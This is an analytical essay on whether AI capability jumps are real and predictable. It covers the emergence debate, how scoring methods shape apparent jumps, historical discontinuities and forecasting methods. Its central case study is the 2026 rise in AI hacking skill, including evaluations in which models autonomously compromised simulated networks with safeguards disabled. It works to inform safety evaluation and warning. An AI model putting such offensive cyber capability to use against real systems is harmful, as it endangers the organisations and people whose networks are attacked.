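"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in capability come from how it is measured. The jump disappeared when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of as simply right or wrong. Under the strict scoring, asking many more questions showed that even the smallest models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just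 two scoring methods: one gives a point only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model's top choice is correct.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced an apparent emergent ability by changing how they measured performance. They trained simple networks to compress and reconstruct small pictures, and the error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to have suddenly acquired a new skill.

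"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that some reported jumps in capability appear to be mirages, but it does not claim that language models cannot have real ones.

### What later work settled

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tracked each model's pre-training loss, which is its average error in predicting its training text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size.

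On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages. On these, every model's scores stayed at the level of random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

Du and colleagues repeated the exam questions with continuous measures, which should have removed the jump if scoring had caused it. The probability that models assigned to the correct option still turned upwards at the same point. The Brier score, a squared error that had made jumps vanish for Schaeffer and colleagues, started to improve earlier. However, this score can improve just because a model becomes less overconfident, without getting any better at picking the right answer. On a question with four options, where a lower score is better, a model that puts full confidence in a random option has an expected Brier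 score of 1.5, while a model that spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75.

Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat and then climb gradually. A tester who checked often would catch the climb while scores were still low, but the flat stretch before it would give no warning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sharper changes. Several continuous measures of small models' behaviour, such as word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same moment, which suggests a real internal reorganisation. However, these changes in small models are still far removed from dangerous capabilities.

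The 2023 theory explains many of the 2022 jumps but not all, because some abilities do stay at chance until a model is good enough at predicting text in general. To tell the two kinds of jump apart, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump. A claim of emergence that survives these checks is more credible. Whether anyone can use such signs to predict an ability in advance is a separate question, discussed later.

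### Fifty steps in a row

A jump produced by the way a task is scored can still be dangerous, because a modest gain in accuracy per step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). At 98% per step, it finishes about 36% of the time.

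| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 1.5% |
| 94% | 4.5% |
| 96% | 13% |
| 98% | 36% |

Every two points of accuracy roughly triple the chance of success, so almost two-thirds of the total gain comes from the last two points. A tester who counts only finished tasks could easily miss the early gains. At 90% accuracy, a model has about a 60% chance of failing all of its first 100 attempts.

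Changing the score would smooth this curve without changing how suddenly the danger appears. A weapon with one faulty part may not work, for example. If the harm depends on finishing the whole task, the all-or-nothing score measures the danger, while the smooth score measures progress towards it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a related point that, in the debate as a whole, a metric's mathematical form matters less than what it indicates about mastery of the task.

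The mirage argument is therefore reassuring because it suggests that warning is possible. If jumps like this one come from multiplying per-step accuracy over many steps, that accuracy is a precursor, and it rises long before the first success. But to use it, testers also need to know roughly how many steps the harmful task has. At 90% accuracy per step, a model would complete a 20-step task 12% of the time, over 20 times as often as a 50-step one. Testers who overestimate the number of steps will expect the danger much too late.

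Real tasks also allow error correction and repeated attempts, which the formula leaves out. A model that errs on 10% of steps but notices and repairs half of those errors is effectively 95% accurate per step, which raises its chance of completing 50 steps from 0.5% to about 8%. An attacker can also try again after failing. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 40% chance that at least one works. If each has a 36% chance, five attempts give a 90% chance. The danger therefore begins at a low success rate when failure sets the attacker back little and goes unnoticed, and at a higher rate when a single failure alerts the victim.

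### Useful all at once

The point at which an ability becomes useful depends on the purpose. A program that works a third of the time would be too unreliable to run a bank but might be very useful to someone trying to rob it. An ability can therefore improve at a constant rate for years and have almost no effect until it is good enough for someone's purpose.

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped suddenly in 1919. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how ships held the record until the first non-stop flight, which took about 16 hours and was around four times as fast as the fastest liner. On a chart of crossing speeds, the flight appears as more than a century of progress in a day. But planes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903. They were missing from the chart because they could not yet fly the 1,600 or so miles across, and by the time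 they could, they were far faster than ships.

The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, produced an even larger jump in the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get that far, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the record by a wide margin. The precursor was in the speed of rockets, a different measure from the one that jumped, and Grace thinks that someone who followed it could plausibly have predicted the jump.

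Programming may be a recent example from AI. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay supported by the research group Forethought, argues that coding agents have greatly changed software engineering, and a few people told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand. Yet METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, stayed on its existing trend during the change. Lewis suggests that earlier models might already have been good enough, and that products and working habits needed time to catch up. If so, the delay between ability and effect gave people some time to notice. Attackers with ready-made tools might need less time to adapt, which is relevant to the rise in AI hacking skill during 2026.

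### Gaps between checks

Sparse checks also played a part in the emergence debate. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so their scores can't show whether performance jumped or rose steadily between those two sizes.

Infrequent testing can also make steady growth look like a sudden jump. If a skill doubles every four months, a tester who checks every four months sees three doublings in a year, while one who checks once a year sees a single eightfold increase. That increase is surprising only to someone who does not know the growth rate, but nobody knows the rate for a skill that has never been measured.

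Release schedules can make progress seem slower or faster than it is. Lewis imagines a chart that rises by one place whenever a model takes the lead, and a company with a very strong unreleased model. If the company published the model all at once, the chart would rise by one place and progress would seem slow, but if it first published 100 small upgrades leading up to that model, the chart would show an unprecedented burst.

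Jumps that appear only because testing is infrequent are the easiest kind for a developer to avoid, because it can test copies of a model throughout training, as Anthropic does. Outsiders depend on what the developer shares. METR saw Claude Mythos 5.2 well before its release, but a government that relied on public releases would have seen the same progress later and all at once.

### A ruler with uneven marks

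Calling a jump in capability large assumes that someone can measure its size, and Lewis argues that this isn't possible for AI. Comparing the sizes of two gains requires an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount. On the Celsius scale, for example, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has this property, although many can rank models reasonably well.

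The simplest case is a jump in a test score. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay that Lewis builds on, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A sudden rise of 20 percentage points means a model solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one missing skill that 60 similar problems required. The score is the same either way, so telling the two apart requires looking at which problems the model solved.

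More elaborate measures have the same weakness. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that scores follow a particular S-shaped curve, so going from 27% to 50% on a test counts as one unit of progress and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Epoch AI's comparison found that a straight line cut off at both ends fits the data just as well. Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same, but it could change the size of the gap between two neighbouring models.

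The time horizon is naturally measured in minutes, but using minutes to measure capability gives strange results. Lewis gives a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so by this measure one update would have added more capability than all previous progress in AI. Counted in doublings, the same gain is about 1.3, which is good but not historic. Lewis prefers doublings because each increase in a task's difficulty seems to multiply the time people need for it, though he does not regard a doubling as a fixed amount of ability either.

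A capability jump is defined by comparing a gain with the earlier trend, so whether a gain counts as a jump depends on how that trend is extended. If a time horizon doubles at regular intervals, a straight line drawn through the past figures in minutes will fall short every time, and every new model will seem to be a jump. None will if the line is drawn through the number of doublings, which rises at a constant rate. Calling a model "a huge leap" therefore means little unless the speaker names the measure and the curve used to extend it.

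The objection does not apply to two kinds of claim: that a model can do something specific that earlier models could not, and that it could do so earlier than forecasters expected. The second is unaffected because a date does not depend on the units of a capability scale. Thresholds of the kind developers use need only the first, so Lewis's argument weakens trend charts more than it weakens a promise to act once a model can, for example, help a novice make a known weapon. Lewis himself would judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk by concrete indicators, such as incidents, insurance premiums and the number of recorded software flaws. Several of these change only after harm has begun. Lewis concedes that economic indicators, which he considers the least bad summary of AI progress, have the same problem.

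### The acceleration of 2024

The best evidence for a real break in AI's recent trend is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI tried fitting eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The others fell in between and included a line with one bend, several smoothly accelerating curves, and separate lines for two groups of models. One group was reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

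A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the later ones and recorded the error, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main test was the average error over the following six months. To avoid mistaking frequent releases for fast progress, Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in a value for every day between record-setting models.

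On the first three measures, the pair of lines fitted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off rise and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study does not establish a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best and there was no acceleration.

Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year, then jumps by 5 points and continues rising at 25 points a year. A forecast based on the old trend would be 5 points too low right after the jump and 20 points too low a year later. Only the initial 5 points of that error would come without warning, because the other 15 come from the steeper slope and build up over months, so regular testing would reveal them.

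It is less clear how general the acceleration was. The three measures that show it consist mainly of programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and which are easy to train for because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML, which did not show it, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, perhaps too little to detect a change.

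Lewis's explanation is that the tests changed at the same time as the models. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards. By his calculation, they separate strong models from weak ones about one and a half times as sharply as older tests, so the same real improvement would produce a larger measured rise. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get longer, from single actions to chains of actions. A small gain on each action becomes a large gain on the chain, as in the 50-step example. WeirdML is a single test throughout and shows no acceleration, which fits Lewis's explanation.

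His case is, as he says, far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if progress had really sped up and the index had measured it correctly. A real acceleration still seems more likely than not, since the apparent one coincided with known changes in how developers trained models and how much computing power the models used to answer. But the three measures share many of the same models and much of the same subject matter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measures would be. The split into reasoning and other models was also made partly in hindsight, so Epoch AI's result is good evidence that a break happened but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

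### How often other technologies have jumped

The history of technology gives a rough idea of how common sudden jumps are. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts studied 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. It measured each advance in years of progress at the previous rate. If a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in 5 years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, which put it 95 years ahead of schedule.

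An advance counts as a discontinuity if it is at least 10 years ahead of the trend, and as a large one if it is at least 100 years ahead. The researchers call it robust if they judge it a clear departure from a well-established trend. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a discontinuity and 12 had a large, robust one. Ten events caused all the large, robust discontinuities. About 1 in 70 new data points was a jump of this kind.

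Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from about half that of TNT to about twice. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure. Grace notes that they relied on a newly discovered physical process, a huge investment and a critical mass of material, below which there is no chain reaction.

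These figures are too high as a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes its cases as heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a list of 50 technologies, 12 of which had "big" discontinuities. If a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share is 4 in 50, or 8%, which may still be too high.

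Measuring a jump in years of progress avoids the problem of units, but the result still depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was roughly 400 years ahead of schedule. But warships of the period had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a hyperbolic curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

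Two of the trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of even 10 years. One is the strength of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other is image recognition around AlexNet, the 2012 program that helped start the boom in neural networks, although the earlier trend there rests on only two years of competition results. AI Impacts often found a change in the rate of progress instead of a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose 0.4 degrees a year before a new family of them was discovered in the 1980s, and almost 6 degrees a year afterward. Reasoning models seem to have sped up AI progress in a similar way, but by less.

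That similarity points to a problem with applying these figures to AI. A field moving at two and a half times its old pace gains a year and a half on its old trend every year, so it would take almost seven years to get 10 years ahead, and probably no single model would count as a discontinuity. But developers test and release models every few months, and a single model that was one year ahead of schedule could arrive before they were prepared for it. That model would not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' rule.

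## A test case: the rise in AI hacking skill during 2026

A model can force big decisions even if it arrives less than a year earlier than expected. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only selected partners access because it was so good at breaking into software. AI developers had worried about AI hacking for years and testers had tracked it closely, so we can check what they expected, what they measured and when.

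### Three years of tracking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI hacking skill since 2023. It began by questioning models in chat, then gave them capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Over two years, AISI studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, looking at their abilities in chemistry and biology as well as hacking.

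A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) adds that these challenges are unrealistic, are too simple for advanced models and represent defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

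Scores had been rising for some time. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That change raised the implied growth in task length from nearly threefold a year to almost sixfold. AISI had therefore noticed, about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that its forecast was too slow, though the new estimate soon proved too slow as well.

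The last big step before Mythos Preview was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls it a notable jump after a year in which models were already sophisticated hackers. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. An extract in *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) records that Anthropic had used the model to find serious flaws almost everywhere it looked. But Opus 4.6 was much worse at turning a flaw into a working attack. In Anthropic's tests with flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. An informed observer in February could therefore have identified turning flaws into working attacks as the skill the model lacked.

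### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. That wider use began on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

By then most of Anthropic's hacking tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show the upper limit of their ability. Anthropic reports in the system card for Mythos Preview that the model solved all 35 challenges it tried from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises, in all ten trials. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6.

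A new test based on Firefox was more informative. Anthropic gave the models 50 groups of crashes from an older version of the browser, with some of its usual protections removed, and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts were not independent evidence of skill. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better. In all, it could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

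Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically to hack, and that the ability followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic's index of general capability also rose faster with this model than before, though how much faster depended heavily on the choice of data. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances its human researchers made without much help from AI.

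Anthropic was more concerned that Mythos Preview could use flaws in attacks than that it could find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into exploits, which are working ways to use them, and combine these into complete attacks. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the release. According to the system card, the company's safety policy did not require the limit, so Anthropic made the most important decision of the episode on its own judgement, outside its if-then commitments.

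On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to release it only to a small set of companies.

### The first independent results

AISI's tests supported Anthropic's account. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks and became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. That average rose by just over a third, while the number of complete attacks went from none to three. This pattern is expected when success requires many steps in a row, and it makes the step count a better early sign than the number of complete attacks.

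The test network had weak security and no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, although it got stuck in the site's ordinary computer systems and never reached the industrial ones.

Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then seemed to show that Mythos Preview was not exceptional. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in that comparison, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to tell the two models apart on this range. A model that finishes it a quarter of the time would finish it at most twice in about 53% of such tests and at least three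 times in the rest.

In mid-May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The new version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

### Was it a real leap?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April was much stronger. For about five weeks, therefore, the British government's published results understated the hacking ability of the model that companies were already using.

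Epoch AI separated the two skills a complete attack needs, finding flaws and exploiting them. To measure exploitation, it combined about 15 sets of tests into a hacking version of its capabilities index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). On that trend, a model with Mythos Preview's score would have arrived in about November 2026.

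Measuring the gain in months avoids relying on index points, which have no fixed size, but the result still depends on a trend line that covers little more than a year. The two confidence intervals also overlap. The largest gains came on newer tests that models had not yet saturated, which strengthens the case for a jump. On the older tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the top, which hid the difference between them. Mythos Preview meets the definition of a capability jump, though the jump would be modest at the low end of the interval.

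The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because models already score near the maximum on every test of that skill alone. Epoch AI looked at 21 large organisations, including some that had used Mythos Preview on their own software. The number of serious flaws they recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a search on that scale might have found many of the same flaws with an older model. Mythos Preview also produced one minor flaw and four false reports when used on curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools.

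Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws but a less certain one in finding them, where it mainly raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This fits well with the February evidence that Opus 4.6 could already find flaws but lacked the skill to exploit them.

Anthropic's next models improved by less, and the next large gain came from OpenAI. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7% of a set of long attack scenarios, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 performed as well as or better than Mythos 5 across its hacking tests.

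### Zero Energy

In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety framework. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

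When the model came out in September, OpenAI reported that it had scored 100% on ExploitBench, so another test could no longer measure further improvement. ExploitBench was one of the newer tests that had helped Epoch AI distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 a few months earlier. A more cautious report from the outside security company Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

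AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. For Zero Energy, the designers followed many standard security practices and did not deliberately add a way in. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, describes the range as a company network whose security design had been reviewed.

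On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had taken over the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

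| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The missing security team matters most, because a model needs little skill at evasion on a network that nobody is watching. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% against 51%.

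Counting only solved runs may also make the progress look more abrupt than it was. But GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the same network, so neither the absence of defenders nor the lack of safeguards can explain the difference between the models.

### How well the warning worked

A useful warning needs a measurable sign, tests that reveal it, people who understand it and enough time to respond. The rise in hacking skill clearly had measurable signs. Scores rose for years, AISI raised its estimate of the growth rate before the jump, and Opus 4.6 had half of the skill that later caused alarm.

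The tests reliably showed that AI was getting better at hacking but kept underestimating how much. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's February estimate within months, AISI's first published results described a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one in use, and its hardest range was solved the first time AISI tested the new models. The tests also gave no reliable estimate of how long a particular defence would last.

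Several institutions understood the signs and acted on them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, and AISI started building harder ranges. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, though nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

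It is still unclear whether there was enough time. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used cheap models and ready-made tools on weaknesses that defenders already knew about. The newest models probably contributed little to these attacks, so the attacks do not show how much time the warnings about those models allowed. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC called for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

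No AI-driven hacking catastrophe had occurred by early December. The warnings may have led companies to restrict models and repair software in time. The danger may also have been smaller than people feared, or may not have arrived yet. So far, all three possibilities would have looked much the same.

### Why hacking is an easy case

The episode is good evidence that monitoring can catch a fast-rising danger that people already have in mind. Despite a jump of seven months, Anthropic recognised the danger before release and changed its plans. The episode is much weaker evidence that monitoring can catch a novel harm, one for which nobody has a threat model, test or threshold.

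All these measurements exist because people had already decided that hacking was worth measuring. AISI had three years of results for comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published scores on the same set of long attack scenarios, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%. Hacking is also unusually easy to test, and few other dangerous abilities have both of its advantages: a computer can check whether the model retrieved the hidden text, and testers can watch a whole attack on a simulated network without hurting anyone.

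The way Mythos Preview acquired its hacking skill is concerning. If general training in coding and reasoning can produce a jump in hacking that nobody aimed for, it can presumably do the same for abilities that nobody tests. If Anthropic had never tested for hacking, its general index would still have bent upward, so the company would have known that the model was better than expected, but not that it could attack software. Staff might have discovered the hacking ability during the six weeks of internal use, since many of them are programmers and would have recognised an exploit. They would be less likely to recognise a danger in a field that none of them knew.

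This case also provides no basis for estimating how often such dangers go unnoticed. Hacking skill is well documented because people were testing for it. If nobody had tested for an ability, there would be no scores to show whether it had jumped.

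## Forecasting a capability before it appears

Testers could track the rise in hacking skill through models' scores, but when no model yet has an ability, they see only failures. Researchers have tried to forecast from those failures in two ways. Some extrapolate from small models to a larger one that nobody has trained yet, and others extrapolate from the early part of a single training run to the rest. Either method could in principle warn of a jump that ordinary tests would reveal only afterwards.

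### Average error is predictable

A scaling law describes how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as developers train larger models on more text. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

loss = e + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and e is the error that no amount of scale removes. Researchers train some small models, fit the constants and calculate the loss of a large one.

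Training compute grows in proportion to N × D. If a developer divides it well between the two, the removable part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, this combined exponent is 0.15, and every hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable loss.

Even this law appears only in well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted it to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 268 million. They found no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, so a forecaster who tunes them carelessly can go wrong before trying to predict abilities.

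### Success at a task is not

The loss is an average over every token in the text, so it can hide a large change in one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires the skill, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero. The average loss falls by 0.0005, which is too small to notice.

Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on the same questions, so loss and ability are connected. But nobody knows beforehand which ability will appear at which loss, so researchers can forecast a model's loss precisely and still not know what it will be able to do.

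In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough with falling loss to allow extrapolation. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up. Details of the set-up also affected the trend. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

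The 39% figure reflects current methods more than AI itself. One test seemed to have no trend only because the models in that study were too similar in loss, and a trend appeared in a study with a wider range of losses. Better measurement could raise the figure. Until it does, a developer has to show that a particular task scales predictably before relying on a forecast for it.

### Predicting one ability from others

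Ruan and colleagues found a way to make such forecasts without training any models. They collected 77 public models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. The models' scores on different standard tests were so strongly correlated that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The most important of these, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%.

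Within a family, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same amount. If S stands for a model's general ability and C for its computing power, a version with one number instead of three is

S = θ log C + ν,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α))),

where each family has its own θ and ν, and each task has its own α and β.

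Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The curves worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and much better than curves based on computing power alone. In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their curves so that they could not adjust them later. By September, the results of 20 new models were also close to the predictions. One of these models was Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, although by default the curves were fitted only to models trained with no more computing power than a particular model with 7 billion.

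That is a long way to extrapolate, but Ruan and colleagues were mostly inferring one ability from others, not forecasting over time. They needed a new model's scores on the standard tests to place it on the curve, so the model already had to exist. A forecast made before training has to start from computing power, and it fails if the developer changes the training method. Some of the weaker models were also already slightly better than chance on the task.

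The method also needs plenty of data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes it as the better tool for predicting a stronger model's scores from weaker models alone, but notes that it was fitted to nearly complete data, with scores from at least ten models on every test. In the paper's own collection of 133 tests, 77% of the scores are missing and some tests have results for only two models. Tests for dangerous abilities probably resemble this sparse collection more than the nearly complete one.

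In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) later tested whether such relationships last. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of finished models exceed at each level of computing power. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the limit kept rising, meaning that newer models did better with the same computing power. They compared models only within the range of computing power they had already seen, so their result provides little evidence about larger models.

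Forecasts based on computing power could be least reliable in the fields that lead to dangerous skills. In mathematics, models scored far lower just after pre-training than they could with further training, which left room for better methods to raise the limit. Anthropic attributed the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview to general gains in coding and reasoning.

Forecasts by date have a similar weakness. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods on 38 existing models, then used one to predict how well AI agents would do on a programming test by early 2026. They forecast 54% for agents with little elicitation, meaning little effort to bring out their abilities, and 87% for the best. Elicitation thus made a difference of 33 points on the same date. They also warned that they had left out recent gains from giving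 models more computing power while they answer.

### Training a weak model on the task

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, can help forecast a capability when every existing model scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning makes weaker models start to succeed, and that the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They measured this shift with different numbers of examples, then extrapolated back to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt to estimate how good a model must be to succeed without fine-tuning.

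They described the score as flat until the loss falls to some level E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B.

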